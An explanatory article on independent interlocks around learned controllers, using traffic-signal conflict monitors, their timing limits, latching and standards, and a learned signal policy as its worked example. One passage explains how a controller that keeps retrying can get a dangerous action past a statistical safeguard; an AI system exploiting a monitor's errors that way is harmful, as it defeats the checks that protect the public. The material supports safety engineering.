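# Independent hardware interlocks as a way to bound learned controllers

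## What is an interlock, and why put one around a learned controller?

At a road intersection with traffic lights, a computer in a roadside cabinet controls which lamps come on and for how long. Suppose a programming error makes it command green on two crossing roads at once. A cabinet that follows AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's *Advanced Transportation Controller (ATC) Cabinet Standard v02.03* (2022), a working-group draft from three US standards organisations, has a second device that detects the two greens, takes control of the lamps from the timing computer and sets the whole intersection flashing. It must do this within 500 milliseconds of the start of the conflict. The device has its own microprocessor and memory, and it responds the same way whatever caused the conflict. The lights keep flashing until someone resets the device.

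Engineers call this device a conflict monitor, a malfunction management unit or a cabinet monitor unit. WSDOT's *Test Method T 423* (2024), Washington State's procedure for testing it, treats several such names as synonyms, and "signal monitor" is a general term for all of them. MARC's *OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a plain-language guide, describes it as an extra piece of hardware at every signal that overrides the controller when it detects an unsafe condition.

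The signal monitor is an interlock, a mechanism that makes a forbidden state or command impossible, or ends it immediately, regardless of the controller's output. Lifts have long had interlocks that keep the doors shut while the car moves and keep the car still while the doors are open. Engineers now want to put interlocks around learned controllers, which nobody programmed line by line.

### The control loop

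Automatic control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state of a physical system, a controller computes a command from the measurements, actuators carry out the command, and the sensors measure the result. At an intersection with traffic lights, the sensors are vehicle detectors, the controller is the timing computer, and the actuators are the electronic switches that power the lamps. A learned controller does the same job, but its behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from written rules. An example is a neural network trained in simulation to choose which road gets the next green light.

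The interlock sits between the controller's command and its physical effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes the general version, in which a safeguard receives the controller's command and the measured state of the system. The safeguard passes the command through unaltered when it is safe to do so, and otherwise changes or replaces it. Runtime assurance is this practice of keeping a system safe while it runs by monitoring an untrusted controller and overriding it when necessary.

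The arrangement works because it separates two kinds of requirement. "Never show green to two crossing roads" is a safety property. At any instant the intersection either satisfies it or violates it, and a device can check which without any traffic data. "Keep delay low" is a performance goal. It is met to varying degrees, depends on how many vehicles arrive and when, and can't be judged by glancing at the lamps. An intersection that showed red in every direction all day would satisfy the safety property but be useless. Hobbs and colleagues make this division the central idea of the approach, with one component pursuing performance and a separate one enforcing the safety constraints.

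An interlock also needs a safe state to put the system in, which is a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing the harm in question. For a traffic signal, the safe state is flashing operation. *Part 4G Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, from the US federal manual, requires each signal to have an independent flasher mechanism, so the fallback display does not depend on the timing computer. In Texas, TxDOT's *Flashing Operation* recommends flashing red in all directions after a malfunction, which drivers treat as a stop sign on every approach. Jefferson County's *Knowledge Base* explains that the lights keep flashing until a technician can fix the fault, so traffic moves slowly, possibly for hours.

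An intervention by an interlock is called a trip, and a trip when there was no danger is a nuisance trip. Designers work hard to avoid nuisance trips. For example, the 2022 cabinet draft forbids the signal monitor from tripping on a conflict that lasts less than 200 milliseconds. Some systems can tolerate more nuisance trips than others. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift can tolerate false detections of a person in the doorway, because passengers can nearly always take the stairs, but it can't tolerate missing someone who is there.

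### Watchdogs and alarms

Engineers often install two other devices that people confuse with interlocks. One is a watchdog timer, which expects a regular pulse, or heartbeat, from a computer and registers a fault when the pulse stops. One signal monitor, whose manual is on Manuals.online, registers a fault when its pulse input has not changed state for 1,500 milliseconds. This catches a frozen computer but not one that runs smoothly while commanding green lights for crossing traffic, because the pulse carries no information about the lamps. A watchdog is still useful as one input to an interlock, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend heartbeat checks for catching failures inside the safeguard itself.

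An alarm detects danger but leaves the response to someone else. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), which proposes a monitor for neural controllers, defines a runtime monitor as a lightweight software module that runs in parallel with the system and issues warnings. A warning is enough only if whoever receives it can act on it. Hobbs and colleagues recount a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The alarms worked. An automatic voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, who was watching from another jet, radioed three times for a recovery, but the pilot was unconscious and did nothing. At about the moment of the third call, an automatic ground-collision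 system, which the air force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The power to override carries a risk that a warning does not. During the development of the same system, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

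### Why advance checking falls short

The obvious alternative to an interlock is to show before installation that the controller never issues a dangerous command. This is laborious but possible in principle for a conventional timing program, because an inspector can find the lines of code that implement each written requirement and check them. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the results score well, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "hold this road at red". In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to this lack of an explicit specification, along with opacity and random variation in the output. They add that a model's good benchmark score does not show that the vehicle or drone that uses it behaves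 correctly, because errors also arise where the model connects to the sensors and machinery.

A learned controller can have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. With twenty inputs, trying only ten values of each gives a hundred billion billion combinations, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second. A real controller may also respond to the order in which its inputs arrive, which increases the count further. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on drones, Slagel, White and colleagues therefore judge inspection, simulation and testing to be either not rigorous enough or not feasible for this kind of software.

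A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, and researchers have proved properties of some neural networks. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge this work but find that learned controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Five years later, Zheng and colleagues report that proof methods also have trouble scaling to the large general-purpose models now used in vehicles and robots. Small networks with few inputs are much easier to verify, and some infrastructure controllers may be of this kind.

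Operators also retrain a learned controller when conditions change or a better method comes along, and retraining can change any of the weights. Evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one, so a proof or test campaign that takes a year is of little use for a controller that changes every month.

### The argument for a separate safeguard

If a small device can block every dangerous output, the claim that the system is safe can rest on that device instead of the controller. Engineers can then treat the controller as a black box, and can retrain or replace it without repeating the safety analysis. Verifying the device also gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this promise separation: the safety case, meaning the structured argument and evidence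 that a system is acceptably safe, is about the device and not whatever produces the commands. In the F-16, likewise, the unverified controller was the pilot, and the recovery system worked without any model of what the pilot was thinking.

This is a strong claim, because it covers every possible controller, including one that happens to find the safeguard's mistakes. Wan and colleagues show how the claim fails for a common design. Suppose the safeguard judges each proposed action with a statistical test that wrongly admits a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the controller proposes another action whenever one is rejected. If all the proposals are dangerous and the test's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The controller doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen, since many modern planners work by retrying. Wan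 and colleagues recommend fixed rules with no element of chance, so that statistical error can enter only through measurement. A signal monitor applies such a rule when it compares the green lamps against a stored table.

Hobbs and colleagues themselves ask, "who checks the checker?" Someone has to verify the safeguard to a high standard, so it strengthens the safety argument only if it is much simpler than the controller. This is a reason to keep machine learning out of the safeguard. A worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) does so because the guards need more assurance than the learned component, and machine learning inside them might make their behaviour unverifiable.

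An interlock is not always worth adding. It adds cost, more parts that can fail and another target for attackers, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against one where a simple controller could do the whole job. They also reject the idea that a safeguard makes it acceptable to have no confidence at all in the learned controller.

### Five premises

The argument for an interlock works if someone can specify the danger, sensors can measure it, a safe state exists, there is time to act, and the interlock is independent of the controller. A traffic signal meets these conditions unusually well, so it is a clear example but may make the argument look stronger than it is for other systems.

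The danger at an intersection is easy to specify because it fits in a table. The signal monitor stores which pairs of movements may have the right of way together, and any other pair is a conflict. Few hazards can be specified this way. Hobbs and colleagues cite the view that specification is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Interlocks have the same problem, because an interlock enforces only its written rule and doesn't prevent harms the rule omits.

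A sensor may also measure only a stand-in for the danger. Jefferson County notes that a collision or strong wind occasionally twists a signal head until drivers on the wrong road can see its green. The intersection is then dangerous even though the voltages in the cabinet are correct. Deliberate interference is worse. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) constructs two different courses of events that give the monitor identical readings, so no error rate describes the problem, and the monitor may be unable to evaluate its condition for taking over. Wan and colleagues prove a related limit, that a safeguard cannot be both highly reliable and highly useful when it cannot distinguish situations that call for different decisions.

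A lift can reach a safe state by stopping, and a car usually can too. A fixed-wing aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs a fallback such as a safe holding circle, and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Cutting the power would not make either one safe, so a trusted controller has to keep steering. In the simplex architecture, the backup controller does this.

A safeguard's timing matters because a system can be heading for harm before it breaks any rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet hit the wall, but no brake can stop it in time. A safeguard for that car must act well before the forbidden event. A traffic signal monitor can wait until the conflict has begun, because half a second of conflicting green lights is much shorter than the time a waiting driver takes to notice the change and pull into the junction.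 The time between checks matters too. While working to prove that one drone would keep its distance from another, Slagel and colleagues found a maximum interval between checks that the design could not exceed.

Independence requires that the controller have no route to the actuators that bypasses the safeguard, and Wan and colleagues make this an explicit condition of their result. They also require that the safeguard's decision not depend on anything the controller supplies at the time, since a faulty controller may supply false information about itself. Physical independence is harder to define exactly. A single event, such as a power surge or an overheated circuit board, can disable both the controller and the safeguard, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

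### Grades of separation

How well a design resists common-cause failure depends largely on what the controller and the interlock share. Hard-wired relays share the least with the controller. If a contact on a lift door sits in the motor's supply circuit, opening the door cuts the power, and no program can make the motor run while the door is open. The interlock also has no software of its own that could contain a bug. However, relays can express only simple conditions, such as "if this is open, that is off".

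A separate processor with its own sensing can enforce more complex rules, such as a table of permitted combinations with time limits. The signal monitor is an interlock of this kind. It reads voltages at the lamp outputs, so it checks what the lamps are doing even when that differs from what the timing computer commanded. The separation is good but not complete, because in the 2022 draft the plug-in cards that switch the lamps also measure the voltages and send the readings to the monitor.

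A partition on the same computer is the cheapest arrangement and the weakest. The operating system reserves memory and processor time for the safeguard, which can protect it from many software faults, such as a crash or an overrun in the controller's program. But both programs still depend on one processor, one clock, one power supply and one operating system, and an intruder who gains control of that operating system controls both. The general theory does not require separate hardware. Hobbs and colleagues describe the monitor, the backup controller and the switching logic as functions that may sit on one physical component or several, so a proof about those functions can be correct even for a design in which a single failed chip disables both the controller and its safeguard.

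## How does a traffic signal's monitor prevent conflicting greens?

A signal monitor's main check reads the lamp circuits, so it can react to conflicting greens only once both are on and doesn't prevent them. Some of the monitor's other checks detect a fault before it causes a conflict.

### From command to lamp

A timing computer works at low voltage and most street signals run on mains power, so electronic switches sit between the two. The U.S. Access Board's guide *Interfacing Accessible Pedestrian Signals (APS) with Traffic Signal Control Equipment* describes the usual kind, which takes a 12-volt input for red, yellow or green and puts 120 volts on the matching wire to the street.

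The cabinet that AASHTO, ITE and NEMA specify has an extra step between the computer and the lamp. The computer sends a message along a data line to an interface card, which pulls an input on a plug-in switch pack down to nearly zero volts. The switch pack then connects the lamp to the mains. Each switch pack contains six switches. Each set of three (red, yellow and green) makes up a channel, which normally serves one movement, such as northbound traffic going straight ahead.

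Conflicting greens can result from a bug in the program, a garbled message, a switch stuck closed, or damaged insulation that lets current leak from one lamp wire to another. A monitor that reads the lamp wires can catch all four faults, while one that checked the computer's commands would catch only the bug.

In the 2022 draft, the switch pack samples each lamp wire at least 1,920 times a second and calculates an effective voltage over two mains cycles, about 33 milliseconds. It sends the result over a second data line, which the monitor controls, so the readings don't pass through the timing computer.

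A U.S. Access Board guide describes a conflict monitor as "really a voltage monitor". Voltage alone doesn't show that a bulb is lit, since a wire can carry 120 volts to a dead bulb. According to the guide, an ordinary monitor detects burnt-out bulbs only when every bulb on the channel has failed, so some agencies also require a current sensor. The 2022 draft includes one in every switch output, because a lamp that draws no current is probably dark.

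The draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA also gives the monitor two rules for when a lamp counts as "on". For the conflict check in a 120-volt cabinet, a lamp is on above 25 volts and off below 15. For the missing-signal check, it is on above 70 volts and off below 50. A lamp wire at 40 volts, perhaps because of a damaged cable, therefore counts as on in the conflict check and off in the missing-signal check. Both rules treat a doubtful voltage as the more dangerous case. As a result, some harmless electrical faults will also stop the signal.

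### The table of permitted pairs

The monitor compares the active channels with its stored table, which has one entry for every pair of channels. The table below is for a plain crossroads with one channel per approach and no turning signals. A 1 means the two movements may run together, and a 0 means they conflict.

| | Southbound | Eastbound | Westbound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 1 | 0 | 0 |
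| Southbound | | 0 | 0 |
| Eastbound | | | 1 |

Suppose northbound and southbound traffic have a green, and the computer turns the eastbound signal green too. The northbound-southbound pair has a 1, but eastbound has a 0 with each of them. A single 0 is enough to start the timer for a trip. The same happens if the northbound signal has already changed to yellow, when cars may still be crossing, because the draft counts a channel as active when its green, yellow or pedestrian "walk" light is on.

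The monitor only needs to check pairs of channels, however many are active, because whether two paths through an intersection conflict doesn't depend on any third stream of traffic.

Real intersections need bigger tables. The US patent *Multi-channel AC conflict monitor* (Hill, 1975) gives the example of an intersection with four straight-ahead movements and four left turns. Every movement on the north-south street conflicts with every movement on the east-west street. On the same street, the two straight-ahead movements are compatible with each other, as are the two left turns, and each straight-ahead movement is compatible with the left turn from its own side. Of the 28 possible pairs, 8 are permitted.

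A monitor with *n* channels stores one bit for each of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 32 channels of the 2022 draft need 496 bits, or 62 bytes. Every bit is 0 by default, so a blank table permits no pairs. If an installer leaves out a legitimate pair, the intersection will go into flash the first time the computer uses it, but an installer who permits a dangerous pair gets no such warning.

The table must be stored where the timing computer can't change it. The monitors in NEMA's *Traffic Controller Assemblies with NTCIP Requirements* (2016), a standard from the US electrical manufacturers' association, use a plug-in programming card, on which a technician fits a wire jumper for each permitted pair. The draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA replaces the card with a memory key that plugs into the front of the monitor. The monitor can read the key but can't write to it, and a technician needs a separate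 device to change its contents. A 16-bit check value shows whether the data are intact. If the monitor can't read the key correctly, or if someone closes the cabinet door without the key in place, the intersection goes into flash and stays there.

### How long a fault may last

Each check has a time limit so that electrical noise doesn't cause nuisance trips. The figures below come mostly from section 6.3.5 of the 2022 draft and may change in a final version. USDOT's *Understanding User Needs for Transportation Field Cabinet Systems Using ATC 5301 v02*, a federal training supplement, dates the previous version to March 2019.

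| Fault | Must not trip below | Must trip at | What ends the flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conflicting channels active | 200 ms | 500 ms | Manual reset |
| Two colours lit on one channel | 200 ms | 450 ms | Manual reset |
| No colour lit on a channel | 1,200 ms | 1,500 ms | Manual reset |
| Lamps differ from the states the computer reports | 1,400 ms | 1,600 ms | Manual reset |
| 24-volt supply down to 18 volts or less | 200 ms | 500 ms | Manual reset |
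| No messages from the timing computer | not given | over 600 ms | Clears itself twice in 24 hours, then latches |
| No messages from a switch pack | not given | over 300 ms | Clears itself twice in 24 hours, then latches |
| Mains below about 82 volts | not given | over about 700 ms | Clears itself |

Two further rules require the yellow to last at least 2.7 seconds, give or take 0.1 seconds, and at least 2.7 seconds to pass between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one. The monitor can't detect a short yellow until it ends, so here too it acts after the mistake. The limit is the same everywhere, so a yellow of 2.9 seconds passes on a fast main road as well as on a quiet street.

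By checking for two colours on one channel, the monitor can detect a fault before it causes a conflict. If the switch for the northbound green sticks closed, the fault has no visible effect while the northbound signal is supposed to be green. When the computer then commands yellow, green and yellow are lit together. The monitor must trip within 450 milliseconds, more than two seconds before the computer can properly give eastbound traffic a green.

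The mismatch check is the slowest of the lamp checks, but it also helps technicians diagnose conflicts. When the monitor trips on a conflict, it also reports whether the lamps differed from the states the computer had reported. If they did, a technician should look for a bad switch or a damaged wire. If they didn't, the computer probably commanded both greens.

A conflict lasting between 200 and 500 milliseconds may or may not cause a trip. The gap is there because a single exact limit would be impossible to meet. Each voltage reading takes about 33 milliseconds, the message to the monitor takes a little longer, and no two clocks agree perfectly. With two limits, a manufacturer can set the real threshold anywhere in the gap, and a tester can check that the monitor ignores a clearly short conflict and catches a clearly long one. Two compliant monitors can therefore respond differently to the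 same 300-millisecond conflict. Eberle Design's *CMUip-2212 Cabinet Monitor Unit Operations Manual*, for a monitor of the same model type as the one in the draft, gives a figure of at least 350 milliseconds, halfway between the two limits.

A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in 500 milliseconds and just under 3 metres in 200, so the vehicles most exposed to a conflict are those almost at the stop line when it starts. The monitor keeps the period of false information very short, but it can't undo what drivers did during it, so the danger doesn't end when the lights begin to flash. A car at that speed needs more than 20 metres to stop, and a driver who was slowing for a red and saw it turn green may already have moved back to the accelerator.

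These time limits can also miss a fault that keeps stopping and starting, because it never lasts long enough to count. Eberle Design gives the example of a faulty switch that turns a green on for 100 milliseconds about every 200 milliseconds. The lamp is lit half the time and drivers can see it, but each pulse is far shorter than 350 milliseconds, so the ordinary conflict check could miss the fault. The company's monitor has an extra function that combines repeated pulses into one event and trips after 1 to 10.4 seconds, depending on the length and frequency of the pulses. A car at 50 km/h travels about 144 metres in 10.4 seconds, so this protection is much weaker than the half-second rule. The draft's list of monitoring functions doesn't include this extra function, and a technician can turn it off on the Eberle monitor with a jumper.

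### From trip to reset

Suppose northbound and southbound traffic have a green when the switch for the eastbound green sticks closed. The timing computer is working correctly and has commanded red for eastbound traffic. The switch pack measures 120 volts on the eastbound green wire and reports it, the monitor finds a 0 in the table, and the clock starts. When the time is up, the monitor cuts the current to the coil of its output relay, whose contacts open within 30 milliseconds.

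The relay coil carries current during normal operation and none during a fault, so a broken coil or a loss of power to the monitor has the same effect as a trip. Engineers have used this arrangement for decades. The manual for the *NSM-3E Signal Monitor Unit*, which follows an older standard, describes an output relay that also loses its current during a fault.

The cabinet has to disconnect the stuck switch from the lamp, because the timing computer never turned the eastbound green on and so can't turn it off. A heavy-duty relay called the main contactor supplies the switch packs with power for the lamps. Between the switch packs and the lamps, flash transfer relays connect each lamp wire to either its switch pack or the flasher, as a USDOT block diagram shows. After a trip, the lamps are connected to the flasher, so the computer's commands and any failed switches no longer affect them.

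The flasher times its own flashes, at 50 to 60 a minute. In the design by AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, it is the same model of card as a switch pack and works as a flasher because of the slot it is in. Using one model makes it easier to stock spares, but a design flaw in the card could affect both normal operation and the fallback.

Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026), California's edition of the federal rules, specifies what drivers should see during flashing operation. All greens go dark except an arrow that is always lit in normal operation. The main road normally flashes yellow and the side roads flash red, unless all approaches flash red. Two approaches may both flash yellow only if they don't conflict, so the rule against conflicting signals applies to the fallback display as well as the normal one.

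When a signal goes into flash on a schedule, for example late at night, the rules forbid it from changing from green to red without a yellow in between. When the monitor trips, the change to flash may happen at any time, so a driver on the main road may see a green turn straight into a flashing red. This is one reason nuisance trips are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience.

The monitor also checks the flasher, but it can do little if the flasher fails, because the intersection has no second fallback. If a flasher output stops switching between on and off for more than 2.6 seconds, the draft requires the monitor to set a warning flag for the timing computer but does not allow it to trip.

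### Faults that latch and faults that clear

A conflict latches, so the signals keep flashing after the conflict ends until the monitor is reset, normally by a technician pressing a button on its front. Turning the power off and on again doesn't end the flash. Without latching, a loose wire could switch an intersection back and forth between normal operation and flash, and each return to normal would be another chance for a collision. Under the draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA, a reset counts as a single event, so a stuck or taped-down reset button doesn't disable the monitor.

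After a dip in the mains voltage, however, the monitor lets the signal recover unaided once the voltage returns, after a minimum period of flash that the agency sets between 6 and 16 seconds. A dip isn't evidence of a fault in the wiring or the program, and a thunderstorm may cause one at hundreds of signals at the same time.

Lost messages fall between these cases, because one interruption may be electrical noise but several in a day suggest a failing part. The first and second interruptions in 24 hours clear themselves, and the third latches. A power cut can release this kind of latch, but the count then restarts at two, so the next interruption latches again. If the timing computer stops sending messages, recovery requires at least one good message in each of ten consecutive 100-millisecond periods.

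The signal returns to normal operation in stages. After a reset, the monitor keeps its relay in the fault position for another 500 milliseconds and alerts the timing computer to the coming start-up. Caltrans recommends that a signal leaving all-red flash show a steady red in every direction for at least 6 seconds. The main road then gets the first green.

### Checks on the monitor itself

The monitor is a small computer and can freeze like any other, so a separate circuit checks that its processor is still running. The processor has to send this circuit a pulse at least every 50 milliseconds, and if none arrives for 500 milliseconds, the circuit forces the intersection into flash. The fault latches, though a power cut can clear it. Like any watchdog, the circuit can't detect a mistake in the program or a wrong entry in the table.

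Other tests check for damaged memory. When the power comes on, the monitor writes patterns to its working memory and reads them back. It also compares its stored program with a known check value, and repeats this comparison during operation at a rate of at least 1,024 bits a second.

The timing computer and the monitor also check each other. In NEMA's design, they regularly exchange information over a data link, which older monitors lacked. The computer can read everything the monitor records, so an agency can diagnose a fault from its office. The link makes a failure on either side easier to notice, but it also connects two devices that are supposed to be independent.

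### What US and European rules require

In the United States a monitor is compulsory. The rules in Caltrans' edition require an independent flasher, a manual switch that starts flashing, and a conflict monitor circuit that can also start it. Flashing must continue if someone switches off or removes the timing computer, the monitor or both, so a technician can replace either device while drivers still see a valid display.

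CEN's *Traffic signal controllers* (2017), the European functional safety standard EN 12675, defines a controller as "equipment driving and monitoring traffic signals". The 2017 revision added monitoring to the definition. Unlike the US rule, the definition doesn't require a second device for monitoring, though a manufacturer can still give the checks their own processor.

The fallback also differs. After a fault, European signals flash yellow or go dark, with no flashing red to act as a stop sign, so drivers have to rely on priority signs or the general rule of the road. US rules prohibit flashing yellow on two conflicting approaches.

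The CEN standard covers much the same dangers as the US documents. It lists a missing red, a green for conflicting traffic, a wrong sequence and wrong timing. Its conflict faults include not only two conflicting greens but also a green on one road while the red on a conflicting road is missing, and missing reds on two conflicting roads. It defines a missing or unwanted signal by the brightness of the light, which is closer than voltage to what a driver sees.

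The standard separates major faults, which put the signal into failure mode, from minor faults, which the controller must be able to identify and record. Each country decides which faults are major by choosing from a set of classes. A broken red lamp could therefore put a signal into failure mode in one country but only be logged in another.

### Monitors since the 1970s

Conflict monitors appeared when relays and motor-driven switches still ran many traffic signals. Hill describes two earlier patents from the early 1970s. Clark and colleagues' monitor compared the active signals using fixed logic, so it couldn't handle changes in the signal's sequence. Jarko and colleagues' monitor had a wiring matrix that a technician could rearrange by hand for each intersection.

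Hill's monitor used solid-state electronics and read the outputs of the lamp switches. When two conflicting outputs were on together, an electronic gate produced a signal. After a delay set by a timer, a relay switched the lights to flashing. All of these parts have counterparts in the 2022 draft.

Hill's design let the timing computer disable part of the monitor's logic so that it could deliberately show greens that normally conflict, for example to clear vehicles from an intersection beside a railway crossing before a train arrived. But a faulty computer could in principle have switched off part of the device meant to catch its faults. The 2022 draft takes the permitted pairs from the memory key alone.

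NEMA's *Traffic Control Systems* (1989) defines a signal conflict monitor, in wording that dates from November 1975, as a device that continually checks for conflicting signals and produces an output when it finds them. According to USDOT, monitors under that standard had 3 to 18 channels. A 2006 cabinet standard had 28, and the current family has 32. Going from 18 to 32 channels raises the number of channel pairs from 153 to 496.

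Early monitors had a separate wire to each lamp circuit. When NEMA replaced the 1970s standard in 1992, it listed the large number of connections as a weakness because each one could fail. The new standard moved much of the cabinet's communication to a data link but kept direct wires for the monitor's voltage readings. In the 2022 draft, those readings also travel by data link.

Today's monitor also has a program that users can update through a front-panel port, and the timing computer still has a little control over the monitor. The memory key can hold four lists of channels exempt from the missing-signal check, and the computer selects which list applies. This could suit a signal that is meant to be dark for part of the day. The lists are empty by default, the computer can't edit them, and they have no effect on the check for conflicting greens.

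## What can bad timing logic still do at a monitored signal?

Even if the monitor works perfectly, so that conflicting greens never stay on together for more than half a second, the timing computer can still bring the intersection to a standstill. The monitor checks which lamps are on together and how long the changes between them last, but not whether the timing suits the traffic.

The monitoring functions listed in the 2022 draft from AASHTO, ITE and NEMA include no minimum green and no maximum red. In a normal sequence, the only durations they check are the yellow and the gap between conflicting greens. A controller can therefore keep the main road green forever without failing these checks. Every channel has exactly one lamp lit, no two active channels conflict, and the lamps match the states the computer reports. The computer also keeps sending its regular messages, so it passes the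 check for a frozen computer.

A steady red in every direction passes the same checks. It may be worse for drivers than flashing red, which means stop and then take turns, because a steady red leaves them with no rule for when to go. Some will eventually decide the signal is broken and drive through it.

Very short greens waste time because every change of phase takes a fixed number of seconds. (A phase is a set of movements that get a green together.) *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a learned signal controller, uses a typical sequence of 15 seconds of green, 3 of yellow and 2 of red. With four phases, the cycle takes 80 seconds, and some road has a green for 60 of them. If the controller cuts each green to 5 seconds, the cycle takes 40 seconds, and only 20 of them are green. The green share falls from 75% to 50%, and the real loss is larger because the first driver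 in each queue needs a moment to start.

Pedestrians face a more direct danger. The draft has no rule for how long a person needs to cross, so its checks allow cross traffic a green about 2.7 seconds after the "walk" light goes out. At 1.2 metres a second, someone who has just stepped off the kerb covers about 3 metres in that time, on a four-lane road that may be 14 metres wide.

A signal's monitor cannot detect bad coordination with other signals, because it reads only the lamps at its own intersection. At 50 km/h, a group of cars takes about 50 seconds to travel between two signals 700 metres apart. If the second signal turns green 50 seconds after the first, the group drives straight through. If it turns red at that moment instead, almost everyone stops, even though the lamps at both intersections are correct.

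### A side street held at red

Suppose a side street carries 300 vehicles an hour, or five a minute, and a fault keeps it at red for ten minutes, with every display during that time legal. Fifty vehicles queue. The first driver waits ten minutes and the last hardly waits at all, so the average wait is five minutes and the total delay is 250 vehicle-minutes.

The delay continues after the light turns green. If vehicles leave the queue at 30 a minute while five a minute join it, the queue takes another two minutes to clear and adds about 50 vehicle-minutes of delay. At 7.5 metres per vehicle, the queue is 375 metres long at its peak, which may be enough to block the next intersection.

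If vehicles arrive at a steady rate of *a* per minute and the red lasts *T* minutes, their total waiting time during the red is ½*aT*² vehicle-minutes. On this street, where five vehicles arrive per minute, an ordinary one-minute red causes 2.5 vehicle-minutes of waiting and a twenty-minute red causes 1,000. Because the harm grows with the square of the red's length, even a generous limit on that length prevents most of it.

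Average figures can hide such an event. The busiest intersection in a field trial by Zou and colleagues handles more than 21,000 vehicles on a peak day, and 250 vehicle-minutes spread over that many vehicles comes to 0.7 seconds each.

Delay also shifted onto side streets in California in 2026, though less severely. According to Caltrans' *Highway 68 Corridor to Move to Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, nine signals in Monterey County were due to switch on 4 May to adaptive control, in which software continually adjusts the timings to measured traffic. The county's transport agency, TAMC, describes the system as AI, but its account doesn't show that the timing rules were learned through training.

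TAMC's *SR68 Corridor Operations & Safety Evaluation* (2026) compares a week in April with a week in May. The average delay in the peak direction on the main road fell by about 5 seconds per vehicle in the morning and 6 in the afternoon. The average delay on the side streets rose by 10 seconds in the morning and 28 in the afternoon, when it went from 46 to 74 seconds. Drivers turning left or coming from side streets complained repeatedly about long waits for a green light.

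On these figures, the afternoon change reduces drivers' total delay only if the main road's peak direction carries more than about 4.6 times as many vehicles as the side streets. The data are also weak. Vehicle counts were erratic in May and June, and the April week may not be a clean baseline because engineers had resumed testing the adaptive system in March. In timed drives reported in TAMC's *State Route 68 Corridor Operations Evaluation* (2026), a morning trip took 13% less time after the change and an afternoon trip took 14% more.

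The Highway 68 system already had limits, which TAMC calls guardrails. The vendor, Miovision, set them using Caltrans' advice and existing timing plans, and Caltrans can adjust them. The extra side-street delay arose within those limits. Traffic engineers also accept longer side-street delays when they set timings by hand to favour a main road, so this was more a policy choice than a malfunction, but no monitor could have distinguished between them.

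### How a controller learns signal timings

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It makes a decision, receives a score for what follows, and adjusts its numerical weights to make high-scoring decisions more likely. The rule it learns for choosing a decision in each situation is its policy.

Zou and colleagues describe how a learned traffic signal controller is usually set up. The state is what the controller can measure, such as the queue in each lane, the delays and the displays at neighbouring signals. The action is choosing the next phase or its length. The reward rises when delay falls or when more vehicles get through.

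For example, a controller might find 12 cars waiting on the north-south road and 4 on the east-west road, and choose north-south. Twenty seconds later, 9 cars are waiting in total, so the reward is −9. Training adds up the rewards over a long run of decisions, normally giving later ones less weight, and favours the policy with the highest total. This training happens in a simulator because the early attempts would badly disrupt traffic on a real street.

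The controller in *Traffic-R1* is a small language model that reads a written description of the traffic and chooses one of four phases. It first trained on 3,000 traffic situations for which human experts had approved or supplied the right answer. It then controlled a simulated grid of 16 intersections, where the reward depended on average queue length and waiting time.

A reward based on totals can produce very long waits even if the training has no errors. Suppose one car is waiting on a side street while the main road carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, or one every three seconds. To serve the car, the signal must stop the main road for about 15 seconds: 5 to change over, 5 of green and 5 to change back. About five main-road vehicles stop for an average of 7.5 seconds, adding roughly 38 vehicle-seconds of delay. Leaving the side-street car waiting adds only one vehicle-second per second.

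If training gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next half-minute, the controller scores higher by leaving the car waiting. The calculation is the same half a minute later, so the car may not get a green until others queue behind it or the main road has a gap.

Designers can change the reward, for instance by penalizing the square of each driver's wait. This makes long waits rarer in training, but it doesn't set a maximum. A policy can still perform badly in traffic it wasn't trained on, and only a separate rule can cap the wait there.

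### Three layers between the policy and the lamp

A learned policy doesn't need to control the lamps directly. The first layer of protection is to limit its choices. Zou and colleagues define each phase as a set of lanes that can move without conflict, so the policy can't request crossing greens. A designer can also restrict the policy to certain timing plans or to small changes in green length.

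The second layer is the timing computer's own minimum times. If the policy requests a change after two seconds, an ordinary signal controller still finishes the minimum green, then runs the yellow and the red clearance before starting the next green. Many controllers also have a maximum green. That timer typically starts only when a detector registers a vehicle on a conflicting road, so a broken detector can leave a side street at red indefinitely.

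The signal monitor is the third layer. The table compares what each layer can do about five faults in a policy.

| Fault | Limits on choices | Controller's own times | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens for two crossing roads | Prevent it if every available phase is free of conflicts | Don't prevent it by themselves | Ends it within 500 ms |
| Yellow of one second | Prevent it if the policy can't set the yellow | Prevent it | Trips after the yellow ends |
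| Green of two seconds | Can prevent it | Prevent it if the minimum is longer | No check |
| Side street at red for ten minutes | Prevent it if they include a maximum wait | Prevent it if a maximum green applies and the detector works | No check |
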